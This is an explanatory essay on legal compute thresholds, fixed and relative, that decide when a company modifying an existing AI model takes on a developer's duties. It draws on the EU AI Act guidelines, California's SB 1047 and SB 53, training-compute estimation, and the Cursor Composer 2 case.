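# Fixed and relative compute thresholds for modified AI models

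## What a modification trigger is and how training compute is counted

A modification trigger is a rule that determines when someone who changes an existing AI model takes on the legal duties of a model developer. Governments need one because more and more AI products start from a model that another company trained. The best-known triggers rely on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. The main disagreement is whether to set the threshold at a fixed number of FLOP or at a fraction of the FLOP used to train the original model.

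The software company Cursor built Composer 2, a coding model released on 19 March 2026, by further training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Open-weight means that anyone can download the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its outputs. The launch post did not mention Kimi. Cursor acknowledged the base model within two days, after Moonshot's staff had examined Composer 2, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026).

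Cursor employee Lee Robinson said Kimi accounted for roughly a quarter of the total compute behind Composer 2 and Cursor's own training for the rest, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. The Decoder instead reports that he said a quarter of the *pretraining*, which would make Cursor's share of the total larger once its later training is counted. The figure comes from an employee's remark, and nobody outside the company has audited it.

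### Who must document and test the result

In the European Union, the party that places a general-purpose model on the market is its "provider". The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the provider's duties: technical documentation for the authorities, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Open-source releases can be exempt from some of these duties. For the most capable models, which the AI Act calls models with systemic risk, the provider must also test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that fall short up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

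The Act does not specify whether the provider of a modified model is the original developer or the modifier. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg consider the possible readings, including one under which only the original developer ever has duties. They object to this reading with the example of an organisation that takes another developer's systemic-risk model and trains it on hate speech. The organisation would not be a provider, and the original developer did not do the training and may not know of it, so nobody would have to evaluate the resulting model, which is far more harmful. Hacker and Holweg conclude that some modifiers must become providers, but concede that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

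Making every modifier a provider would also be burdensome, since developers repeatedly fine-tune popular models, often for small and harmless purposes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore reserve provider status for changes that significantly alter a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. That standard is sensible but hard for a company to apply to its own changes, so a compute trigger replaces it with a numerical threshold.

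It can even be hard to tell who modified a model. Cursor worked through the hosted platform of a third company, Fireworks AI, according to a Moonshot statement reposted by Simon Willison (2026). The European Commission notes that control over the weights may be an important factor in such cases.

### Kinds of modification

**Pretraining** is the first, large training run, which gives a model its general abilities. The developer feeds the model a vast body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gradually adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts each next token better. A modifier can resume pretraining on other data. For example, Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining on a large mix of mostly code.

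**Fine-tuning** continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers or worked mathematics problems. It uses the same underlying operations as pretraining. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) distinguishes the two only by the amount of training, the type of data and the effects. Some fine-tuning methods update only a small set of added parameters and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

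**Reinforcement learning** trains a model on scores instead of examples. The model attempts a task, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For Composer 2, Cursor sampled a coding problem, had the model produce a group of solutions and updated the weights according to their quality. Both generating the attempts and updating the weights use compute.

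**Distillation** trains one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another. It transfers some of the larger model's ability to the smaller one without changing the larger model's weights. It fits the idea of "modifying a model" least well, since the smaller model may be a separate network. Hacker and Holweg place it at the far end of their scale of customisation, beyond fine-tuning.

Some changes to a model involve no training. A company can write elaborate prompts, adjust settings such as "temperature" (which controls how random the outputs are), or connect the model to a library of the company's documents. Any of these can change how a product behaves, but a trigger that counts training compute doesn't cover them because they use none.

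### Estimating the compute

Training compute is the total number of operations used in training, which is easy to confuse with the speed of the chips. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 running at that rate for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 floating-point operations (FLOP), and the compute of a training run is the sum over all its chips.

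A developer who knows the size of the model and the amount of data can skip the hardware altogether. For most language models a good approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in training, counting a token again each time the run repeats it. The 6 comes from the way training works. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by a value and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations per parameter per token. It then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, at roughly twice that cost, so another four.

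For a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP

The European Commission treats training compute above 10^23 FLOP as an indication that a model that can generate language is general-purpose, and the EU AI Act sets a presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP. The 7-billion-parameter model's training compute is just below the first threshold and about 1/120 of the second.

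The formula assumes a dense model, which uses all of its parameters on every token. Many large models are not dense. Kimi K2.5, for example, has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for any one token. For this model, it makes sense to set N to the number of active parameters, because using the total would overstate the compute by a factor of more than thirty.

The other common method multiplies the number of chips by seconds of use, peak speed per chip and average utilisation. The European Commission applies it to an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. Assuming a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, training took about 10^23 FLOP. This method suits reinforcement learning better than 6ND does, because chip-hours include time spent generating attempts.

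Neither method is exact. The Commission accepts any estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, that margin runs from 5.9 × 10^22 to 1.1 × 10^23, which includes the 10^23 threshold. A 30% error can change whether a company's estimate crosses a nearby threshold, but it hardly matters when the estimate is a factor of ten away.

### Four forms of the rule

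Four letters are enough to write down the main designs. B is the training compute of the base model, the one that somebody modifies. M is the compute spent on the modification. T is a fixed number of FLOP that the rule-maker picks, and r is a fraction that the rule-maker picks. The modifier takes on a developer's duties when:

- **M > T**: the modification alone uses more than a fixed amount of compute.
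- **B + M > T**: the base model and the modification together use more than a fixed amount.
- **M > rB**: the modification uses more than a set fraction of the base model's compute.
- **M > max(T, rB)**: the modification uses more than the fixed amount or the fraction, whichever is higher.

Rules that use only T are fixed thresholds (also called absolute thresholds in the literature), and M > rB is a relative threshold. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, included a fixed threshold for fine-tuning, M > T. The Commission's guidelines use the relative threshold M > rB, with r set at one third.

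The forms can give different results for the same modification. Suppose a company trains the 7-billion-parameter model on another 1 trillion tokens, so that M is 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, half of B. If, for illustration, T is 10^23 FLOP and r is one third, M is below T but above r × B.

| Rule | Comparison in FLOP | Duties for the modifier? |
|---|---|---|
| M > T | 4.2 × 10^22 against 10^23 | No |
| B + M > T | 1.26 × 10^23 against 10^23 | Yes |
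| M > rB | 4.2 × 10^22 against 2.8 × 10^22 | Yes |
| M > max(T, rB) | 4.2 × 10^22 against 10^23 | No |

With T lowered to 4 × 10^22, all four rules apply. Any argument about the form of a rule is therefore partly an argument about the numbers in it, and a critic can make any of the four seem unreasonable by choosing a bad T or r.

The forms also require different information. If Robinson's account of Composer 2 is right, M is about three times B, which is enough to show that M > rB for any r below 3. A rule that includes T requires a count in FLOP, which this ratio doesn't provide.

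### Why regulators use compute at all

Regulators care about what a modified model can do and what harm might follow. Compute is a proxy for both, and the case for using it is mostly practical.

Companies plan large training runs in advance because the runs are expensive, so they can estimate training compute before training begins and calculate it before release. Capabilities cannot be tested until there is a model. The European Commission adds that compute combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples into a single figure, so the Commission does not need a separate threshold for each.

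Training cost also rises with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, assuming cheap rented chips and excluding staff and experiments. On the same assumptions, the 7-billion-parameter model would cost around $60,000. A high threshold thus tends to exempt small firms and university groups and apply to companies that can afford a compliance department. This protection weakens as chips get cheaper, because smaller firms can then afford the same number of FLOP.

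Outsiders can check training compute, at least in principle. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can confirm a claim about compute without seeing the training data or the model's design. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is also hard to game, because with a given method, a developer who uses less of it ordinarily gets a weaker model. Better methods lower the compute needed for a given capability, but Heim and Koessler regard this as gradual progress in the field rather than evasion. Pistillo and Villalobos are more concerned and list several techniques, including distillation, that let a developer use less training compute without losing capability.

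The link between compute and capability rests on scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as training compute rises. Lower error tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability with greater potential for harm. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, accept that each of these links is loose and that compute is "only a very crude proxy for risk". They would use a threshold only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and would use capability tests to decide which safeguards a developer must adopt. The Commission also concedes this weakness, calling compute an "imperfect proxy".

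These arguments were about whole models, and only some apply to modifications. The arguments from early knowledge and cost still apply, because a company that trains a model further can count its own chip-hours. The argument from scaling laws does not, because researchers fitted those laws to pretraining compute. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pretraining. They argued that later training lacked scaling laws, that re-measuring every fine-tuned version would be a heavy burden, and that fine-tuning was too small to matter. It usually took around 1% of pretraining compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Composer 2's further training used something like 300%, so the last reason no longer holds for at least some modifiers, but scaling laws for later training are still missing.

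## The case for a fixed compute cutoff

With a fixed cutoff on the compute used for the modification, M > T, a company can tell from its own records whether it has taken on a developer's duties. It doesn't need to know B, the compute used for the base model, which the original developer may never have published. Cursor could have checked Composer 2 against a fixed cutoff by counting its own chip-hours, without asking Moonshot for B.

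A high fixed threshold also protects small companies, whichever model they start from. Legislators worked out this design in most detail in California's SB 1047, whose final threshold was 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Reaching it would take about 6,000 A100 chips running at half their peak speed for a year. By the 6ND formula, someone fine-tuning a model with 32 billion active parameters, like Kimi K2.5, would need about 156 trillion training tokens to use that much compute, so nobody would do it by accident. GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, a twelfth as many, according to leaked specifications that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites in *SB 1047* (2024) but warns may be unreliable. Nathan Calvin, who was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, promises in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that "smaller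 fine-tuning runs will never produce obligations under the bill".

Supporters also argue that duties should fall on developers who can afford them. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $21 million. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, defended it on these grounds in a statement quoted in MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, saying he wanted duties for "well-resourced developers" and none for startups. A percentage threshold doesn't guarantee this by itself, because a third of a very small model's compute may cost only a few thousand dollars.

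A fixed number may also be easier for cloud companies to apply. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, and to assess whether the customer intended to train one. An operator can compare a customer's chip-hours with a fixed number. To apply a threshold set as a fraction of the base model's training compute, it would often have to ask the customer which model they were using, because it often can't see this itself.

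Under SB 1047, a modifier sometimes needed to know slightly more than its own compute use. The fine-tuning rule applied only to "covered models", which had to exceed 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training cost. A company whose fine-tuning exceeded the rule's threshold therefore had to find out whether its base model was covered, though it didn't need to know exactly how much compute had been used to train that model. A company below the threshold didn't need to check.

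### How SB 1047 changed from a percentage to a number

Early drafts of SB 1047 set no limit on how much a model could be modified and still count as a "derivative model." They exempted derivatives from most duties and left the original developer responsible for them. Only an entirely independently trained model did not count as a derivative, so a company could have trained an open-weight model for ten times as long as its maker had and still have produced a derivative. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, considered this its biggest flaw. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, he objects that anyone who released open weights might have been liable for unrelated models that others later trained on top of them.

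The 5 June 2024 draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) introduced a relative threshold. Under it, a fine-tuned model no longer counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning took more than 25% of the compute used to train the original.

That version lasted about two weeks. The Assembly privacy committee heard the bill on 18 June, and the amendments proposed in its analysis removed the 25% clause. Under the new wording, a model counts as a new covered model if it was made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model. The committee passed the bill as amended by 8 votes to 0, and the Assembly amended the text on 20 June, according to the bill history at FastDemocracy. A 19 July client summary from the law firm Orrick (2024) gives the fixed number and mentions no cost test for fine-tuning.

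After amendments on 15 August added the cost test, fine-tuning had to reach 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million at average cloud prices. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate then approved the amended version by 30 to 9 (Bustamante, 2024, *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*). The governor vetoed it in September.

| Version | A modifier became the responsible developer when |
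|---|---|
| Before 5 June 2024 | Never, whatever the size of M |
| 5 June 2024 | M > 0.25 × B |
| 20 June 2024 | M ≥ 3 × 10^25 FLOP, on a covered base model |
| From the August amendments | M ≥ 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost above $10 million, on a covered base model |

The public documents don't explain why the percentage was removed. The committee's analysis goes through its amendments one by one and discusses the new number at some length, mostly critically, but never mentions that it replaces a percentage. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, comes closest to giving a reason. Writing on 1 July to two investment firms that opposed the bill, he explains that he had accepted several amendments to avoid sweeping in startups, so that a fine-tuner would have duties only after using "massive amounts of compute". This supports a high threshold but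 doesn't explain why it should be in FLOP, since a large percentage of a covered model's compute would also be massive.

Replacing the 25% threshold with a fixed 3 × 10^25 FLOP made little difference for the smallest covered models. For a base model trained with exactly 10^26 FLOP, 25% is 2.5 × 10^25, slightly below the fixed number, and the two thresholds are equal for a base model of 1.2 × 10^26. The change did make the bill simpler to apply. The 5 June draft had required original developers to give fine-tuners enough information to calculate the 25%, and the June amendments removed that duty along with the percentage. Neither Wiener nor the committee gives this simplification as the purpose of the change, though it is a plausible one.

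Calvin presents the $10 million floor as protection for open-source developers, under the heading "Addition of Permanent Fine-Tuning Threshold". By "permanent" he means that no government agency could change it, so small developers would not have to worry about what a future regulator might do. Only the legislature could lower the floor, by passing another law.

### Who was responsible on each side of the line

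Above the threshold, the fine-tuner became the developer of a new covered model and had to meet every requirement the bill placed on companies that train such models from scratch. Before training, it had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. It had to test the model before release, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. If a violation led to harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could fine it up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30% for later violations.

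Below the cutoff, the fine-tuner had no duties under the bill. The original developer remained responsible and had to take reasonable care that neither its own model nor other people's modified copies caused or "materially enabled" a critical harm, meaning roughly mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain kinds of event. Ordinary negligence law would still have applied to everyone.

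A high cutoff therefore protects small modifiers by leaving the original developer responsible for more modified models. The privacy committee pointed out that the original developer would have to guarantee the safety of its model under any fine-tuning up to nearly a third of the original compute, and said, "It is not clear that this is possible." It worried that a model's behaviour can begin to change after a tiny amount of fine-tuning, far below any threshold considered for the bill. The August amendments eased the problem by requiring reasonable care instead of "reasonable assurance" of safety, but they did not change the division of responsibility.

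The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group and an opponent, also raised a competition concern. In comments that the committee reprinted, it argued that special treatment for derivative models would entrench incumbents by pushing companies to build on the largest existing models instead of training new ones. This is a fair point about any generous exemption for modifiers. A company that wants a model of covered size could add 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training to someone else's and have no duties, while a rival that trained its own from scratch would have all of them. But most startups could never have afforded to train such a model from scratch, and without the exemption they would have no strong model available.

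Mowshowitz defended the 25% version on different grounds. He argued that if others change a model using more than a quarter of its original compute, the result becomes theirs. If they use less, the original developer should bear the consequences because "you did most of the work". He based responsibility on who made most of the model, not on who could afford an audit.

The argument is convincing below the 25% threshold. A modifier at exactly 25% has contributed 0.25/1.25, or 20%, of the total compute, so up to the threshold the original developer has always contributed at least 80%. Just above it, the original developer has still contributed nearly 80%, yet the modifier becomes responsible for the whole model. A strict authorship test would set the threshold at 100%, where the modifier's compute (M) equals the original developer's (B). Mowshowitz allows for this when he writes that "we can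 talk price" on the number, and he doesn't claim that 25% follows from his principle.

A fixed cutoff is a poor measure of authorship. The larger the base model, the smaller the share of its training compute that 3 × 10^25 FLOP represents, so a modifier could become responsible for a model that is almost entirely someone else's work. Supporters of the fixed cutoff can accept this, because they would put duties on the modifier for having the money and staff to test the model before release. That is a good reason for testing and reporting duties, which a well-funded modifier can carry out whoever did the earlier training, but a weaker reason for liability for harm, since people usually expect blame to follow contribution.

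Even after the switch, Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* calls the final bill, with its fixed number and floor, the best light-touch bill anyone was going to get. Mowshowitz summarizes the bill as holding the fine-tuner responsible if it spends over $10 million and passes the FLOP threshold, and the original developer responsible otherwise.

The final wording doesn't quite achieve that result. The California Legislature's enrolled text defines a fine-tuned derivative as a copy of a covered model fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Under a literal reading, a $1 million fine-tune costs too little to count as either a new covered model or a fine-tuned derivative, so the original developer's duties toward derivatives might not extend to it. The drafters seem to have copied the cost test from one definition into the other without reversing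 it. A court would probably have read the clause as its sponsors intended, but the bill was vetoed, so no court had to interpret it.

### Counting the base model and the modification together

California returned to the subject with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025. The act sets a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations but uses the form B + M > T. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than that amount, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model.

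Adding up the compute from every training stage has a clear advantage when one company does all the training. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then spends 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Neither stage reaches the 10^26 threshold, but together they used 1.2 × 10^26. A rule that looked at each stage separately would miss this model, and a developer could stay under the threshold indefinitely by calling each new round of training a modification. The sum also fits the idea behind the original threshold, which is to measure the total compute used to train a model, however the company divides the work.

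Adding up compute across stages works less well when the stages belong to different companies. Suppose an open-weight model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and a student fine-tunes it with 10^20, about four days on a single A100 at peak speed. The total is above 10^26, but it already was before the student began. If the student's version counts as a frontier model and the student counts as having trained it, the student could be a frontier developer. On this reading, the fine-tuning compute M can be arbitrarily small, and every hobbyist who adjusts a large open model has a developer's duties.

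Other wording in the statute suggests that the student is not a frontier developer. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model, or begun to, and who has used or intends to use at least as much compute on it as the frontier-model definition requires. The student has used far less than 10^26 FLOP. However, the required amount includes compute from the original training run, and the statute does not state plainly whether the same person must have done that run. Someone could therefore argue that the base model's compute already makes the student a frontier developer. The narrower reading is more sensible, since the legislature can hardly have meant to treat hobbyists as frontier developers, but one more sentence in the statute would have made this clear.

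Under the narrower reading, a person must have used 10^26 FLOP personally, so a company that modifies someone else's model is covered only when M alone exceeds 10^26. For downstream modifiers the rule becomes M > T, with a T more than three times as high as SB 1047's. If one company trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and a second trains it for another 2 × 10^25, the finished model is over the threshold at 1.1 × 10^26, but neither company is a frontier developer because neither used 10^26 itself. The wording therefore covers far too many modifiers under the broader reading and almost none under the narrower one. The broader reading would also remove the main convenience of a fixed cutoff for modifiers, because someone who starts from a model near the threshold can't compute B + M without knowing B.

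### How fixed numbers age

The most common objection to a fixed number is that it goes out of date, becoming either too high or too low. The privacy committee described how each could happen to a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which in June 2024 was roughly ten times the compute of any existing model. As data and model designs improve, the committee wrote, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP might one day be able to cause critical harm, and the threshold would then be too high. Alternatively, models trained with 10^26 FLOP might prove harmless, and in five years it could make no sense to test them rigorously when others were a thousand times larger. The threshold would then be too low, and the agency would be overwhelmed with paperwork about unimportant models.

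Supporters reply that an agency can update the number. Wiener gave this answer when the startup investor Y Combinator complained that 10^26 might not capture the risks of future models. The final bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required the Government Operations Agency to issue new regulations by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, setting one threshold for initial training and another for fine-tuning. The agency had to consider the compute used for models already found likely to cause critical harm, comparable federal thresholds, and the views of academics, industry and the open-source community. A nine-member board had to approve the regulations. If the agency missed the first deadline, the original thresholds would stay in force.

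The reply works if an agency can change the number and has the staff and evidence to do so every year. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions annually but can only recommend changes, so the number stays at 10^26 until the legislature changes it.

Dollar floors are harder to defend. SB 1047 required a fine-tuner to pass a FLOP test and a cost test, so in practice the higher of the two decided the matter. If p is the market price of one FLOP, the rule amounts to

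M > max(T, $10 million / p)

As the price of compute, p, falls, the second term rises. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $10 million buys 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is less than T, so the FLOP test sets the threshold. Once the price drops by a little more than half, $10 million buys 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the cost test sets the threshold instead. If the price fell to a tenth, $10 million would buy 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and a modifier could use more compute than the bill's original threshold for an entire covered model without taking on any duties. The bill also adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation from 2026, which would have raised the threshold further.

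The $10 million floor also weakens the reply about updating, because the agency could change T but not the floor. Mowshowitz expected 3 × 10^25 FLOP to cost less than $10 million by January 2027, when the agency's power began, and concluded that in practice the agency could raise the thresholds but not lower them. By the formula, he is right once the price has fallen that far, because lowering T below $10 million / p has no further effect. If prices had stayed at Heim and Koessler's level, the agency could still have lowered the line, but only to about half its starting value. The privacy committee had noticed the same problem with the $100 million test for whole models and accepted that the legislature might have to act.

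Opponents of the bill also attacked the cost test. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) objects that a company that trained a model above the threshold would be regulated in perpetuity, while a competitor that trained one six months later might face no regulation because compute had become cheaper. The letter predates the $10 million floor, but the floor has the same effect. Two companies could fine-tune the same base model with the same amount of compute, and only the earlier one would have duties. The critics also feared that regulators would go through companies' accounts to establish what a run had cost. This objection is weaker, because the bill relied on the developer's own estimate of the cost at average cloud prices, not on what the company actually paid.

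A fixed cutoff makes sense if a model's danger depends on what it can do, regardless of how it compares with other models. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon is no safer because it has become cheap to make, and Mowshowitz warned that the models outside the bill would grow stronger as compute became cheaper and training methods improved. The best argument for letting the threshold rise holds if what matters is how a model compares with the best available. When $10 million buys 10^26 FLOP, many companies can make a modification of that size, and imposing duties on each of them would burden a lot of people in order to examine models that are no longer unusual. Mowshowitz made a version of this argument about the $100 million test. He thought the largest developers would soon be spending far more than that, so a model below the threshold would usually be weaker than others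 already on the market.

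## The case for a fraction of the base model's compute

If the threshold is a fraction of the base model's compute, the amount of further training that makes someone a provider rises as companies train larger base models, so no agency has to revise a number every year. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the European Union's threshold this way. They appeared on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply.

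### The one-third criterion and its legal status

The European Commission starts with the standard of a significant change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, then sets a numerical threshold for it. The standard applies to downstream modifiers, who change a model but are neither its original provider nor acting on that provider's behalf. The Commission draws on its Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type.

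The number is an "indicative criterion" for applying that standard:

M > B / 3

The guidelines don't bind providers, and the Court of Justice could interpret the AI Act differently. The Commission says it will always need to assess cases individually. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company deciding whether to prepare documentation has good reason to treat the criterion as a rule.

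It is less clear whether a modifier that uses less than a third of the original compute can still become a provider. When deciding whether a model is general-purpose, the European Commission expressly allows exceptions in both directions, so a model above 10^23 FLOP may fall outside the definition and a model below it may fall inside. The passage on modifiers does not expressly allow exceptions. In its FAQ, the Commission writes that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it specifies as using more than a third of the original compute. On that reading, the hate-speech fine-tune that worried Hacker and Holweg creates no new provider, because it needs very little compute. Under the standard itself it might, because it could significantly change the model's risk. A regulator who wanted to act against such a modifier would have to rely on the standard and explain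 why the FAQ does not rule this out.

Law firms also differ on whether crossing the threshold creates a new model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) treats a modification above one third as creating a "new" model, while Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) observes that the Commission seems to avoid calling the result a new model. The difference could matter for older base models, because providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Clifford Chance concludes that the rules should still apply to a third party that significantly changes such a model after August 2025. A modifier can therefore have duties up to two years before the base model's provider does.

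### Equal treatment of large and small models

The European Commission justifies the relative threshold by noting that training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. A modification typically means training the model on additional data, and the compute needed to train on the same data is typically proportional to the model's parameter count. Under a fixed threshold, two companies could train on identical data and only the one with the larger base model would become a provider.

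The Commission wants "equal treatment of models regardless of the number of their parameters". It argues that modifying a small model takes less compute, so a lower threshold for small models need not discourage people from modifying them.

The formula for training compute shows what the criterion amounts to. Let D_base be the number of tokens in the original training and D_mod the number in the modification. Then:

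M / B = (6 × N × D_mod) / (6 × N × D_base) = D_mod / D_base

Because the 6 and the parameter count N cancel, the modifier becomes a provider after training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did, whatever the model's size. For the 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, the threshold is about 670 billion tokens, and it would be the same for a model ten times as large trained on the same amount of data. N also cancels for a model like Kimi K2.5, where it counts only the active parameters.

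If the base model's token count is published, a modifier can compare its own token count with it, without converting either into FLOP.

The derivation also shows a gap in the Commission's argument. If the compute for a given modification is proportional to N, treating models equally requires a threshold proportional to N, which would be the same number of tokens for every model. But a third of B is proportional to both N and D_base, so two models of the same size have different thresholds if one was trained on more tokens.

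The guidelines' annex estimates training compute for eight unnamed models. Model A has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Model C has 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Model C is less than a sixth of Model A's size, yet its threshold is higher, at 4.3 × 10^22 FLOP against 2.5 × 10^22. In tokens, the threshold is 1.1 trillion for Model A and 12 trillion for Model C. If a company further trained both models on the same 2 trillion tokens, it would become the provider of the modified Model A but not of the modified Model C. So the Commission's remark that smaller models have lower thresholds is true only when the models were trained on similar amounts of data.

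There is a better reason for dividing by D_base, although the Commission doesn't give it. In the usual scaling laws, the part of a model's prediction error that more data can remove is proportional to D^(−β), where D is the number of training tokens and β is a positive constant that researchers estimate from experiments. Training on D_mod further tokens multiplies that part of the error by

(1 + D_mod / D_base)^(−β)

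At a threshold of one-third of B, this factor is (4/3)^(−β) for every model. Model C needs far more new data than Model A to improve by the same proportion, because it has already been trained on so much. A threshold set as a fraction of B would then correspond to the same proportional improvement for every model, which a fixed number of FLOP or tokens cannot do.

I think this is the strongest argument for the relative form, but it assumes that the new data resembles the old.

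Modifiers usually choose data that is deliberately different from the base model's. Cursor, for example, trained Kimi K2.5 further on mostly code, and a model can improve a lot at coding from an amount of code that is tiny compared with its original training data.

### When the ratio of tokens misleads

Comparing token counts works when the modifier trains every parameter on a fixed body of text. Other methods use a different amount of compute per token.

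Adapters are small sets of added parameters that a modifier trains while leaving the original network frozen. Each token must still run forward through the whole network, which takes about 2N operations. Training normally also requires two backward calculations of about 2N operations each. One passes the error signal back through the layers, and the other finds how each parameter should change. Frozen parameters don't need the second calculation, so the total falls from 6N to about 4N per token if the adapters are spread throughout the network.

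A modifier can easily miscalculate the compute used to train an adapter. If the adapter has 1% as many parameters as the network, the true figure is about 4N per token. Using only the adapter's parameter count in the formula gives 0.06N, which is too low by a factor of more than sixty. Using the whole network's count gives 6N, and the true figure is a third below that, just outside the Commission's 30% margin.

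Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token because the model has to generate each attempt before training on it. Generating a token takes a forward pass, at about 2N, and training on it takes another 6N. Cursor used separate groups of machines for generation and training. If a developer generates ten attempts for every one it trains on, and all ten count toward its compute, the total is 26N for each token of training.

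A modifier can also enlarge the model. Cursor added layers to Kimi K2.5 and trained them from scratch. These layers predict several tokens at once to make the finished model run faster. They were a small addition, but a modifier who doubled the network's size would use 12N operations per token.

| How the modifier trains | Operations per training token | Training tokens at which M = B/3 |
|---|---|---|
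| All parameters, on existing text | 6N | 1/3 of D_base |
| Adapters throughout the network | about 4N | 1/2 of D_base |
| Reinforcement learning, every attempt used | about 8N | 1/4 of D_base |
| Reinforcement learning, one attempt in ten used | about 26N | 1/13 of D_base |
| All parameters, after doubling the network | 12N | 1/6 of D_base |

The table assumes that the original developer used ordinary pretraining at 6N per token. For adapters and reinforcement learning, N cancels and only the constants differ, so the criterion still applies equally to large and small models. For an enlarged model, N doesn't cancel, and the more parameters the modifier adds, the sooner it reaches the threshold. M and B can be compared as amounts of compute in every case, but a company that relies only on token counts may misjudge whether it has crossed the threshold.

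### Why one third

The equal-treatment argument would support a tenth or a half just as well. For the number itself, the European Commission relies on an expectation that a model modified with this much compute will change significantly, and it connects that expectation to the duties that follow:

- The change in the model's properties may matter to regulators and to companies that build on the model, which justifies documentation.
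- The modifier has probably used a significant amount of data, which justifies a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.
- If the base was a systemic-risk model, the modified version probably presents significantly different systemic risk, and the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the difference in its own risk assessment.

The point about data applies best to ordinary further training, where the criterion compares amounts of data. It applies poorly to reinforcement learning, where the model generates most of the text it learns from, so a developer can use an enormous amount of compute on a modest set of tasks.

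The point about foresight is a good reason to have someone reassess a heavily modified model. It is a weaker reason to set the threshold at a third of the base model's compute, because a small amount of training can also change a model in ways its developer didn't foresee. *Statement of the Consultation for the Commission Guidelines* (2025), by the German research-information institute FIZ Karlsruhe, gives fine-tuning for disinformation as an example of a change far below the threshold.

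The Commission offers no measurements for any of the three. It supports its 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models with the eight models in the annex and shows the calculation for each, but it provides no similar list of modified models with their compute and their capabilities before and after modification.

The drafting history also suggests that the number didn't come from measurements. In April 2025 the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025) proposed fixed cutoffs, also set at a third, but of the thresholds for classifying models. The cutoffs were about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model, whose threshold the draft put at 10^22, and about 3 × 10^24 for a systemic-risk model. The reasons were almost the same as in July. For example, a modification above 3 × 10^21 FLOP could be "expected to display a significant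 change in properties and behaviour" and would have used a significant amount of data.

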